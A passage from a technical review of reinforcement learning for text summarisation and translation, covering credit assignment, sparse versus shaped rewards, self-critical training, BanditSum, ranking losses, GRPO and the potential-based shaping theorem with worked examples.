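| | Chen and Bansal better | *Get To The Point* better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 137 | 120 | 43 |
| Readability | 133 | 128 | 39 |

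The paper reports no significance test for these results. If the workers had no real preference and judged independently, a difference in relevance at least this large would occur about 30% of the time. The readability results are almost even. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that readers preferred either system, although Chen and Bansal's had higher ROUGE scores.

Expert ratings were less favourable. For *SummEval* (2020), a large re-evaluation of summarisation systems, three people who had written about summarisation rated outputs for 100 articles from 1 to 5. Chen and Bansal's system scored 2.38 for coherence, compared with 3.29 for the *Get To The Point* model. The scores for fluency, which the study defines as the quality of individual sentences, were closer, at 4.50 and 4.79. One would expect this pattern from a system that selects and rewrites sentences separately, but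 the ratings don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the rewriter's lack of context. *SummEval* also collected crowd workers' ratings of the same summaries and found almost no correlation with the experts' ratings, which is another reason for caution about the original comparison.

The rewritten sentences also contained more factual errors. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers checked 100 summaries from each system against the articles. They found errors in 26% of the summaries from Chen and Bansal's system with reranking and 8% of those from the *Get To The Point* model. In one case, an article described what could happen if a federal judge approved new police training materials, and the summary stated that the judge had approved them. Falke and colleagues suggest that the system makes more errors because it changes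 the source wording more. Freezing the rewriter prevents reinforcement learning from making its sentences less fluent, but it does not correct errors that the rewriter already makes.

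## Rewarding only the finished summary

A single score for the whole summary avoids the distortions in Chen and Bansal's sentence rewards. A good sentence in an unexpected position still gets credit for matching the reference summary, and a redundant sentence lowers the score. But the model gets only one number for a whole series of choices. This is called a sparse reward, and working out which choices contributed to it is the problem of credit assignment.

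### One number for several choices

An article with T sentences has 2^T possible extracts, as Dong, Shen and colleagues point out in *BanditSum* (2018). For an average CNN/Daily Mail article of 39 sentences, that makes about 550 billion. Models that write word by word have even more possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 possible ten-word headlines.

The chikungunya article illustrates the credit problem. Suppose a model samples the extracts below, whose scores come from Narayan and colleagues, and the baseline is 50. Every sentence in an extract receives the same credit, the extract's score minus the baseline.

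| Extract | Score | Credit to each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 13 | 54.2 | +4.2 |
| 0, 11, 13 | 59.3 | +9.3 |
| 3, 9, 13 | 45.9 | −4.1 |

The first update makes sentence 3 more probable because sentences 0 and 13 are good, although the extract would score 57.5 without sentence 3. The third update makes sentence 13 less probable because the other sentences in that extract are poor, although sentence 13 is the best in the article.

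These errors cancel out over many samples. In a summary with sentences 0 and 13, choosing sentence 11 instead of sentence 3 raises the score by 5.1 points, and with enough samples the model will learn to select it. But replacing sentence 0 with sentence 9 in a summary that contains sentence 3 changes the score by 8.3 points, so the noise from the other sentences is larger than the difference the model has to detect.

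One remedy is to add intermediate rewards. The methods below keep the single score and either narrow the search or compare each output with a better baseline.

### Choosing good extracts in advance

Narayan and colleagues narrow the search before training begins. Their system, REFRESH, prepares each training article and learns from it in four steps:

1. Score every sentence separately against the reference summary and keep the ten best.
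2. Form every combination of these ten, with up to three sentences for CNN articles and four for Daily Mail articles. This gives at most 175 or 385 extracts.
3. Score each extract by its average ROUGE F1, and keep the best five for CNN or the best 15 for Daily Mail.
4. During training, draw one of the stored extracts and apply the REINFORCE update, with the extract's score as the reward.

The model never has to find a good extract by chance, and training needs no further ROUGE calculations. But REINFORCE assumes that the samples come from the model's own policy, while in REFRESH they come from the stored list. The model therefore never learns how badly its own mistakes would score. The update also has no baseline, so it raises the probability of every extract drawn. For the chikungunya article, the five best extracts score between 56.6 and 59.3, so their rewards are almost equal. Training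 on them is therefore close to likelihood training with five good sets of labels instead of one.

The first step also relies on individual sentence scores, which can be misleading. Sentence 11 belongs to the best extract but ranks only tenth among the 15 sentences whose scores Narayan and colleagues report. If they had kept nine sentences instead of ten, REFRESH could not have learned from that extract.

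On the combined CNN/Daily Mail test set, REFRESH scored 40.0 on ROUGE-1, 18.2 on ROUGE-2 and 36.6 on ROUGE-L. The opening sentences of the articles scored 39.6, 17.7 and 36.2. Readers in a small study preferred REFRESH by a wider margin than one would expect from these scores. A similar network by Cheng and Lapata, trained to maximize the likelihood of labels chosen one sentence at a time, scored 35.5 on ROUGE-1.

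That 4.5-point gap probably overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning. Another likelihood-trained model, which used labels chosen for the extract as a whole, reached 39.6. The comparison is not exact because that model used a version of the dataset with the names removed, but much of the improvement may come from judging sentences as a set when choosing the labels.

Another objection to REFRESH is that, after training, it selects the three or four highest-scoring sentences without checking how well they combine. In the chikungunya article, an extract of sentences 1 and 13 scores 56.6, and one of sentences 11 and 13 scores 57.2, so training raises the model's scores for both 1 and 11. But an extract with all three sentences scores only 52.0, partly because sentences 1 and 11 both match "reports", "case" and "of" in the same highlight.

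The sentence scores do partly depend on each other, however, because the network reads the whole article and takes its earlier labels into account. It can therefore learn to give a sentence a lower score after selecting a similar one, but the final selection does not guarantee this.

### Starting from likelihood training

Narayan and colleagues also tried MIXER, a method Ranzato and colleagues had developed for models that write word by word. MIXER performed worse than the likelihood-trained model that used whole-extract labels. Narayan and colleagues suspect that possible sentences are too varied for a method designed for a fixed vocabulary.

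MIXER, short for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce, begins with ordinary likelihood training. The model then continues to learn most of each headline by likelihood but generates the last two or three words itself. REINFORCE uses the complete headline's ROUGE score to update how the model chooses those last words. After several passes through the data, the model generates two or three more words itself, and this repeats until it generates the whole headline.

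The gradual handover makes both the search problem and the credit problem smaller. Ranzato and colleagues describe a model's uncertainty by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each step. On one of their datasets, perplexity is about 50 for a good trained model and close to 10,000 for an untrained one. Over the last three words, the trained model therefore has about 125,000 plausible endings, while the untrained one has about a trillion. Because the earlier words are fixed, only the last few can cause differences in the score.

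In their experiments, mixing the likelihood and reinforcement losses from a random start, without the gradual handover, also failed. Later work on image captions suggests that the likelihood training matters more than the handover. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) started with a likelihood-trained model and had it generate whole captions from the start of reinforcement training. Training was faster than with a gradual handover, and the results were as good or better.

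MIXER still gives every word that the model writes the same reward. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) criticises this assumption and also reports that MIXER is very sensitive to the handover schedule. The paper instead estimates the value of each word by rollouts, in which the model completes the partial caption from that point and the finished versions are scored. This made training faster and more stable, but it required generating and scoring many more captions.

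### The model's own output as the baseline

MIXER's baseline is a prediction of the final score, made by a small regression model. Rennie and colleagues replaced it with the baseline that Parnell and colleagues later used for summaries, the score of the model's greedy output, in which every word is the most probable one. If $w^s$ is the sampled caption, $\hat w$ the greedy one and r the reward, the update is

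$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(r(w^s)-r(\hat w)\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(w^s_t \mid w^s_1,\dots,w^s_{t-1}\big)$$

Rennie and colleagues call this self-critical training. It rewards a sample only if it beats what the model would currently produce in use.

The reward in the caption experiments was CIDEr, which measures agreement with several human captions. Self-critical training reached 106.3, compared with 104.9 for MIXER, 101.9 for MIXER without a baseline and 90.9 for likelihood training. With a stronger model, self-critical training averaged 113.8 over four runs, compared with 113.2 for a learned baseline and 110.4 for plain REINFORCE. Having a baseline therefore mattered more than how it was obtained.

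Rennie and colleagues also tried to give each word its own credit. To judge the fifth word, for example, they kept the first four sampled words, let the model finish the caption greedily, and used that caption's score as the baseline. This brought no significant further gain. But captions are short single sentences, and the result may not hold for summaries, where one score covers many more words.

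In *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory*, Jiang and Bansal (2018) applied self-critical training to multi-sentence summaries, with the ROUGE-L score of the whole summary as the reward. They combined it with likelihood training to keep the summaries fluent. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rose only from 36.70 to 37.02 and ROUGE-L from 33.74 to 34.00. The gain was larger on DUC-2002, a news dataset the models had not been trained on, where ROUGE-1 rose from 37.15 to 39.92.

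Parnell and colleagues found similarly modest gains with PEGASUS, a large pretrained summarisation model. With all the training data, their version of self-critical training improved ROUGE-1 on each of nine datasets, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rose by 0.26 points, but ROUGE-2 fell from 18.15 to 17.74.

The paper also tests a loss that uses two or three candidate summaries of the same document. The loss converts the model's probabilities for the candidates into shares that add up to 1, and training shifts the shares towards the candidates with higher ROUGE scores. With three candidates, ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail was 40.88, almost the same as the self-critical version's 40.84.

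### The whole selection as one action

Dong and colleagues apply the greedy baseline to extraction but treat the task as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, takes one action and immediately receives a reward. In their system, BanditSum, the situation is the article and the action is a complete selection of three sentences. Every episode has a single step, so formally there are no intermediate choices to credit.

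The network gives each sentence in the article an affinity between 0 and 1. It then draws three sentences, one at a time and without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their affinities. If four sentences have affinities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first has a 40% chance of being drawn first. If it is drawn, the second sentence's chance of being drawn next is 0.6 out of the remaining 1.2, or 50%. During training, the system ignores the affinities in a small share of draws so that it keeps trying other sentences.

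For each update, BanditSum draws 20 selections from one article and scores each with the same ROUGE average that REFRESH uses. It then subtracts the greedy selection's score from each of these scores and adjusts the affinities.

Treating the selection as one action does not solve the credit problem. A selection's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its three draws, and the update multiplies all three by the same number, so a useless sentence in a good selection still gets credit. The improvement comes from the baseline and from the 20 samples, in which a sentence can appear with different other sentences. Without a baseline, ROUGE was about two points lower. The model learned fastest with an average-reward baseline, but after one pass through the data it performed about as well with the greedy baseline.

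BanditSum needs no likelihood training beforehand. Fixing the summary length at three sentences helps, because it reduces the number of possible extracts of a 39-sentence article from 550 billion to 9,139. On CNN/Daily Mail, BanditSum scored 41.5 on ROUGE-1, 18.7 on ROUGE-2 and 37.6 on ROUGE-L, compared with 40.0, 18.2 and 36.6 for REFRESH. RNES, which decides on each sentence in turn, scored 41.3, 18.9 and 37.6, but needed likelihood training first.

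Dong and colleagues argue that deciding on sentences in article order favours early ones. To test this, they trained BanditSum and RNES from random starts on 50 articles whose best sentences came early and 50 whose best sentences came late. BanditSum found better extracts faster in both groups, and its advantage was clear when the best sentences came late. It also beat a version of RNES limited to three sentences, so having fewer possible extracts does not fully explain its advantage. The models were evaluated on the articles they had trained on, so the experiment measures how well each method searches for extracts, not how well it summarises new articles.

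BanditSum also weakens the objection to REFRESH's final selection. After training, BanditSum also takes the sentences with the highest scores, but when four people compared the two systems on 20 articles, they ranked it better for avoiding redundancy, with an average rank of 1.30 against 1.55. The test is very small, but it suggests that a network can learn to avoid overlap through its sentence scores if it gets feedback on its own selections during training.

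### Ranking complete candidates

Another group of methods uses whole-summary scores without reinforcement learning. A model generates several candidate summaries, ROUGE ranks them, and a model learns to reproduce that ranking. Zhong and colleagues had already used this kind of training to choose among whole extracts.

Liu and Liu (2021), in *SimCLS*, used two pretrained models. The first, BART, writes 16 different summaries of each article. The second, RoBERTa, turns the article and each candidate into vectors and scores the candidate by their similarity. If the candidates are numbered from the highest ROUGE score to the lowest and $h_i$ is the second model's score for candidate i, the main part of the loss is

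$$L=\sum_i\sum_{j>i}\max\big(0,\;h_j-h_i+(j-i)\lambda\big)$$

A pair of candidates adds to the loss unless the better one outscores the other by a margin, which is λ for neighbours in the ranking and larger for candidates further apart. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the model scores the top three candidates, from best to worst, at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55. The first two are in the wrong order and add 0.11, which is the difference between their scores plus λ. The other pairs are in the right order and far enough apart to add nothing. Another term penalizes any candidate that scores higher than the reference summary.

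In use, the second model scores the candidates without using the reference, and SimCLS outputs the one with the highest score. On CNN/Daily Mail, this raised ROUGE-1 from 44.39, for BART's usual output, to 46.67. Always choosing the best of the 16 candidates would give 54.36, so the ranking achieved a little under a quarter of the possible gain. On XSum, whose summaries are single sentences, the gain was only half a point. Liu and Liu explain that candidates differ less when they are so short.

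In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used one model to write and rank summaries. They first checked how well BART's probabilities reflect quality. For each article, they took the best and worst candidate summaries, which differed by about 20 ROUGE-1 points on average. BART gave the better one a higher probability 54.8% of the time, barely more than chance. Likelihood training had taught it to make the reference summary probable, but not to compare two other summaries.

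BRIO applies the ranking loss to the generator itself and scores each summary by its length-adjusted log probability. This raised the proportion of correctly ordered pairs to 79.6%. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 to 47.78 and ROUGE-2 from 21.17 to 23.55.

The model still needs likelihood training alongside the ranking loss. When trained with the ranking loss alone, it could choose between existing summaries, scoring 47.28 on ROUGE-1, but could no longer write its own. The likelihood loss trains the model to predict the next word, which a ranking of finished summaries does not specify.

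Better ranking also helps the model benefit from a wider search. Beam search builds several partial summaries at once and keeps the most probable ones. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of partial summaries kept from four to 100, BART's ROUGE-1 score fell from 44.29 to 42.79, because the wider search found summaries that were more probable but worse. With the same increase, BRIO's score rose from 47.78 to 48.23.

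Liu and colleagues argue that ranking is more stable than reinforcement learning and less sensitive to design choices such as reward shaping. Their results do not test this directly. The reinforcement learning system in their comparison, GOLD, learns from the reference summaries as demonstrations, so the comparison does not show how well BART would do with whole-summary ROUGE as its reward.

Ranking also has limits. The loss uses only the order of the candidates, so a lead of 0.1 ROUGE points requires the same margin as a lead of 10. A candidate's score is the length-adjusted sum of its words' log-probabilities, so the loss still pushes the log-probability of every word in the summary up or down equally.

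### Comparing a group of outputs

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train a language model on mathematics problems. GRPO brings the comparison of several complete outputs back into reinforcement learning, using it in place of the critic, the second network that predicts the return. In large language models, a critic is typically about as big as the model itself, and it has to predict the return at every token (a word or part of a word), although the reward usually comes only after the last one.

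For each input, GRPO samples G outputs and gives each a reward $r_i$. The advantage of output i is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the output receives this same value. Suppose four summaries of an article have ROUGE scores of 40, 44, 48 and 52. The mean is 46 and the standard deviation is 4.47, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the words of the last two summaries more probable and those of the first two less probable.

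Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. Scores of 45.7, 45.9, 46.1 and 46.3 would give the same advantages as scores spaced ten times as far apart, although differences of a few tenths of a point may mean very little. If all the outputs have the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

The full objective limits how far each update can move the model:

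$$\mathcal J=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}\right]$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in output i, and ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the output. Raising ρ above 1+ε brings no further benefit when the advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 1−ε when the advantage is negative. The last term, weighted by β, penalises the model for moving away from a fixed earlier version of itself.

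GRPO relies on its group of outputs as BanditSum relies on its 20 selections. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, argues that comparing outputs for the same input keeps the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs many more samples per input than earlier methods because an output's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used 64 outputs per question.

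*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same advantage for every token in an output, so credit within the output remains as coarse as before. In the four-summary example, a useless sentence in the summary that scored 52 would get the same advantage of 1.34 as the rest of that summary.

Each token's weight also depends on how the objective averages over tokens. The original version first averages within each output, so a token in a 50-token summary counts twice as much as one in a 100-token summary. *PrAg-PO* (2026) instead averages over all the tokens in the group, which gives them equal weight. The paper describes this as fairer credit assignment, especially for long outputs, and notes that most training libraries have adopted it. The change makes credit more even between outputs of different lengths but does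 not separate good sentences from bad ones within an output.

GRPO also works with rewards other than ROUGE. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used it to train a small language model to summarise several documents together. A larger model lists the main topics of each document and of the finished summary. For each document, the reward measures how well the summary covers the document's topics and how closely the summary's topics match them, then averages these scores over all the documents. This needs no reference summary, but Li and colleagues found that adding ROUGE to the reward improved the results further.

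They also had to reward length separately, because in early trials some summaries were up to five times as long as intended. Their length reward is 1 for a summary of the target length, 0.37 for one twice as long and 0.02 for one five times as long. They combine the topic and length rewards into one number for each summary before GRPO compares the outputs, so excess length lowers the advantage of every sentence in a summary, including the ones worth keeping.

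## Reward shaping from partial-summary scores

Reward shaping adds rewards before the end of an episode. For an extractor, a natural source of these rewards is the score of the unfinished summary. After each pick, the training procedure computes ROUGE for the sentences selected so far and uses the change since the previous pick as the reward. Bae and colleagues train their extractor this way.

Intermediate rewards can also do harm, because a model may learn to collect them at the expense of the final result. This happens with sentence-level rewards when an extractor gets a positive reward for every extra sentence. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of intermediate reward cannot change which policy is best.

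### The shaping theorem

The theorem uses a potential, a number Φ(s) attached to every state s. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the best policies with this extra reward are the best policies without it, whatever the potential. A misleading potential can slow learning down, but it cannot make a bad policy optimal. They also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. If an extra reward for moving between states has to preserve the best policies in every possible task, it must have this form, apart from a simple rescaling of the rewards.

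The proof for episodes that end is short. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, considers an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Let rᵢ be the ordinary reward for leaving state sᵢ and U the ordinary return. The return with shaping is

$$U_\Phi=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big(r_i+\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\big)=U+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The move into each state between the first and last adds that state's potential to the sum, and the move out subtracts it with the same discount, so the two terms cancel and only the terms for the first and last states remain. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the episode's starting state is set before it acts. If Φ(s_N) is zero, shaping therefore changes the return of every episode from that starting state by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

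The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example with two actions that both end the episode. One earns nothing and leads to a state with a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and leads to a state with a potential of 10. The second action is better, but if the agent starts from a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the first is larger when γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that shaping takes back each potential at the next step, but no step follows the last state, so its potential is never taken back.

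The proof also shows why sentence-level rewards, unlike potential-based shaping, can change which summary ranks first. In the earlier example with sentences A, B and C, potential-based rewards would add the same constant to every summary's score. The sentence-level rewards add 0.341 to the score of A+C and 1.161 to the score of all three sentences, which is enough to rank the three-sentence summary first even though it is worse.

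### From words to sentences

*An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) brought potential-based shaping to text generation. Its main task was machine translation, where the model writes a sentence word by word and the target metric is BLEU. The critic predicts the score the model can expect for each possible next word. It has very little to learn from if the only reward comes after the last word.

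Bahdanau and colleagues therefore set the potential of an unfinished translation to its score against the reference translation, and the potential of a finished one to zero. Because they do not discount, the reward for each word is the change it makes to the score. This holds for the last word too, whose reward is the full final score minus the potential of the translation without it.

Bae and colleagues apply the same idea to whole sentences. If $S_t$ is the summary after t picks and R is its summary-level ROUGE-L F1 against the complete reference, the reward for pick t is

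$$r_t=R(S_t)-R(S_{t-1})$$

The empty summary scores zero, so the reward for the first sentence picked is that sentence's own score. Unlike Chen and Bansal's reward, this reward does not depend on matching the reference sentence in the same position.

The table applies the formula to A, B and C, using ROUGE-1 as before.

| Picks, in order | Reward for each pick | Total | Summary-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
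| A, B | 0.750, −0.205 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| A, C | 0.750, +0.159 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| C, A | 0.500, +0.409 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| A, B, C | 0.750, −0.205, +0.169 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| A, C, B | 0.750, +0.159, −0.195 | 0.714 | 0.714 |

After A, the sentence-level reward favoured B, but the shaped reward favours C and penalises B. Once the summary contains A and C, adding B lowers the score by 0.195, so the extractor scores higher by stopping. The shaped rewards always sum to the score of the finished summary because the partial scores cancel, as the potentials do in the proof.

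A single reward still doesn't measure a sentence's worth, because it depends on what the extractor has already picked. C, for example, can earn 0.500, 0.159 or 0.169. Picking the sentence with the largest immediate reward can also rule out the best summary, as in the earlier example, where the best summary leaves out the sentence with the highest individual score. The extractor can learn to skip such a sentence only if each pick also gets credit for the rewards that follow it.

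### What the discount changes

Bae and colleagues cite the theorem to state that their reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is correct without discounting, but they set γ to 0.95 and still use plain differences between scores, although the theorem requires the new potential to be multiplied by γ. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that shaping rewards without this correction are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

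The mismatch can reverse a choice. Suppose one pair of sentences raises the score by 0.75 and then 0.05, and another pair raises it by 0.50 and then 0.31. The second summary is better, with a final score of 0.81 against 0.80. But the discounted returns are

$$0.75+0.95\times0.05=0.7975 \qquad\qquad 0.50+0.95\times0.31=0.7945$$

so training favours the first summary.

Collecting the terms for each partial score shows what the extractor is really maximising. For a summary of k sentences, the discounted return is

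$$\gamma^{k-1}R(S_k)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{k-1}\gamma^{t-1}R(S_t)$$

The weights add to 1, so this is a weighted average of the scores of all the partial summaries. With γ at 0.95 and three sentences, the finished summary's score has a weight of about 90%, the score of the first sentence alone 5%, and the score of the first two sentences together just under 5%.

The distortion is therefore usually small. If two summaries have two sentences each, the worse one gets the higher return only if its score after the first sentence is higher by more than 19 times the gap in final scores. In the example, a lead of 0.25 outweighs a deficit of 0.01. But good extracts often differ by a point or less, as in the chikungunya article.

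Discounting also makes the order of the picks matter. Picking A and then C gives a return of 0.901, while picking C and then A gives 0.889, although both summaries have the same ROUGE-1 score. Discounting therefore slightly rewards the extractor for putting the sentence with the highest individual score first, even if a reader would prefer a different order.

Restoring the missing γ would satisfy the theorem but would not remove the discount's effect on length. Under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policies of the discounted task, where each additional pick shrinks the final score by 5%. An extractor might then leave out a useful sentence, as with Chen and Bansal's stop reward. Plain differences avoid this problem because a last sentence that raises the score always earns a positive reward. Setting γ to 1 is the simplest way to get both decisions right, and it is safe here because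 every episode ends after a few picks.

Discounting can still help because it reduces noise in the credit for early picks, which would otherwise include the full effect of every later pick. A lower γ reduces this noise further but makes the extractor more short-sighted. When γ is zero, each pick gets credit only for its immediate change to the score, so the extractor learns to imitate greedy search. Bae and colleagues do not report a run without discounting, so the net effect of their choice is unknown.

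### The stop bonus

The theorem implies that the stop action should receive zero reward, because shaping subtracts the completed summary's potential from the final score it triggers, and the two are equal. Bae and colleagues instead give the stop action a reward of 0.08 times the final score to make stopping easier to learn.

If the reward for stopping were exactly zero, the stop action would contribute no gradient in plain REINFORCE. The model would learn when to stop only indirectly, from the gains and losses of the sentences it picked instead. Adding a critic provides a learning signal for stopping even at zero reward, because the critic can predict that continuing would lower the score.

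When γ is 1, the bonus adds 8% of the final score to the return. This multiplies every summary's score by 1.08, so the ranking does not change. The bonus breaks the rule that the last state must have zero potential, but this is harmless here because the bonus is proportional to the target metric.

With γ at 0.95, the bonus does not correct the reversal in the two-sentence example. Stopping comes two steps after the first pick, so after discounting, the bonus adds 0.0578 for the summary that scores 0.80 and 0.0585 for the one that scores 0.81. The totals are 0.8553 and 0.8530, so the lower-scoring summary still has the higher total.

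The bonus also slightly discourages useful additions, because selecting another sentence delays it. If a summary scores 0.50, another sentence has to raise the score by about 0.002, or 0.2 ROUGE points on the usual scale, to be worth adding. This is much less than the 0.026 required when the whole final score is given at the stop.

### Shaping as a baseline

Without discounting, and leaving the stop bonus aside, the rewards from pick t to the end of the episode add up to

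$$\sum_{i=t}^{k}r_i=R(S_k)-R(S_{t-1})$$

The shaped rewards from pick t onward add up to the final score minus the score of the summary before pick t. REINFORCE multiplies the update for pick t by this sum. The partial score $R(S_{t-1})$ is already fixed when the extractor makes pick t, so it does not depend on the action and acts as a baseline. Training with shaped rewards therefore has the same expected gradient as paying the whole score at the end, and changes only the noise in the gradient estimate.

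The reduction in noise can be large. Suppose the extractor has picked A, is equally likely to pick B or C next, and then stops. A single parameter controls the choice, and raising it makes C more likely. The table shows the REINFORCE update to that parameter after each possible sample.

| Value subtracted from the final score | Update after sampling B | Update after sampling C | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
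| Nothing | −0.273 | +0.455 | +0.091 |
| Score of A alone, 0.750 | +0.102 | +0.080 | +0.091 |
| Expected final score, 0.727 | +0.091 | +0.091 | +0.091 |

All three methods favour C by the same amount on average. Without a baseline, sampling B makes B more likely, because its final score is positive. With shaping, both samples move the parameter in the right direction. The partial score works well here because it happens to be close to the expected final score.

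Shaping works less well at the start of an episode, because the partial score before the first pick is zero and there is nothing to subtract. A gets credit of 0.909 if the extractor then picks C and 0.545 if it then picks B, the same as with a single final reward. In general, shaping stops a sentence from getting credit for the sentences before it, but not for those after it.

Adding the shaping rewards lowers the value of a state, and of every action in it, by the state's potential. The advantage, which is the difference between the action's value and the state's value, therefore stays the same, as the course notes *Reward Shaping* point out. If the critic already predicted the expected final score exactly, also subtracting the partial score would not help once the critic had adjusted.

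Real critics have less information. The one Bae and colleagues train predicts returns from the article and the sentences already picked, but not from the reference, which the partial score uses. Suppose two articles look equally promising after the first pick, but only one article's reference covers the selected fact. The critic predicts the same return for both, but their partial scores differ. Subtracting the partial score keeps the luck of the first pick out of the credit for the second. This is legitimate because the reference, like the article, is fixed before the extractor acts.

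Results from Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that it is useful to estimate how much of the score is still to come, which a partial score does not show. Their critic can estimate this because it sees the reference translation during training. On a German–English dataset of about 153,000 sentence pairs, REINFORCE with an ordinary learned baseline reached a BLEU score of 20.92 when the model always chose its most probable next word. With the critic's predictions as the baseline, it reached 22.24.

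### A direct test in translation

Bae and colleagues compared their shaped reward with sentence-level rewards, but not with the final score given once at the end, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of shaping from that of using a summary-level score. Wu, Tian and colleagues compared shaping with a single final score for translation in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018). In translation, the complete output is one sentence, so their "sentence-level" reward scores the whole output.

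They trained Transformers, the network design behind current language models, on two datasets of about 4.5 million and 24 million sentence pairs, first with likelihood training and then with REINFORCE. During REINFORCE, they rewarded each translation either once at the end or word by word, using the same score differences as Bahdanau and colleagues. They ran each setting at least five times and averaged the BLEU scores.

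| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| REINFORCE, one reward at the end | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| REINFORCE, shaped rewards | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| REINFORCE, shaped rewards and learned baseline | 27.25 | 34.43 | 24.73 |

Shaping improved BLEU by 0.01 or 0.02 points, which is no practical difference. This would be expected if shaping is a form of baseline and baselines make little difference in this setting. The learned baseline also had little effect, changing the scores by no more than 0.04 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that a well-trained translation model concentrates its probability on a small set of similar translations, so one sample represents them fairly well and there is little noise for a baseline to remove.

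Other training choices affected the scores more than reward shaping did. When the reward came only at the end, producing training samples by drawing words at random from the model's probabilities gave scores 0.16 to 0.28 points higher than producing them with beam search. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the random samples. Adding some likelihood training to the objective raised the scores further, to 27.48, 34.63 and 25.04.

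The comparison covers final BLEU scores, not training speed, so shaping may still have helped the models learn faster. It also started from strong models. In summarisation, where different selections of sentences can have very different ROUGE scores, samples may vary more and a baseline may be more useful, as it was for BanditSum. But to help BanditSum, shaping would have had to improve on the greedy baseline it already used.

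### Where shaping can still help

The equivalence with a baseline applies to REINFORCE, which adds up the rewards that actually follow each action. Many critics instead use temporal-difference learning, where the target for each step is the reward at that step plus the critic's own prediction for the next. With a single final reward, information about the score passes back through these predictions one step at a time, and each prediction may be wrong. Shaped rewards give the critic a reliable signal at every step.

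Bahdanau and colleagues trained their critic this way, and the actor, the network that writes the translation, learned from the critic's predictions instead of from sampled returns. In their test of individual components, the best validation BLEU score over the first ten passes through the data was 23.16 with shaping and 22.61 without it. Some of the scores were still rising when the test ended, so part of the gap may reflect faster learning rather than a better final model. They found that shaping improved REINFORCE's results only slightly.

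Bae and colleagues train their critic on complete sampled returns, so this advantage does not apply to it. Their episodes are also much shorter than a translation of tens of words, so shaping has few earlier rewards to remove from each pick's credit.

Shaping was designed for harder problems, in which an agent may never come across a reward by chance. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, study robot tasks where reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so all failed attempts earn the same reward. They learn a potential from a small model that compares pairs of images and judges which is closer to the goal. They find that this potential speeds up learning even when many of the judgements are wrong. Summarisers trained with ROUGE seldom face this problem, since even poor summaries usually share some words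 with the reference and receive different scores.

Potential-based shaping does not make every learning method explore better, even in sparse-reward tasks. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when the final potential is zero, all attempts that miss the goal still have the same total return. A method that compares only complete returns therefore learns nothing new from them. The same applies to BanditSum and GRPO, which give every part of an output the same credit. If they replaced the final ROUGE score with undiscounted differences between successive partial-summary scores and summed them for each output, every total, and so every update, would be unchanged.

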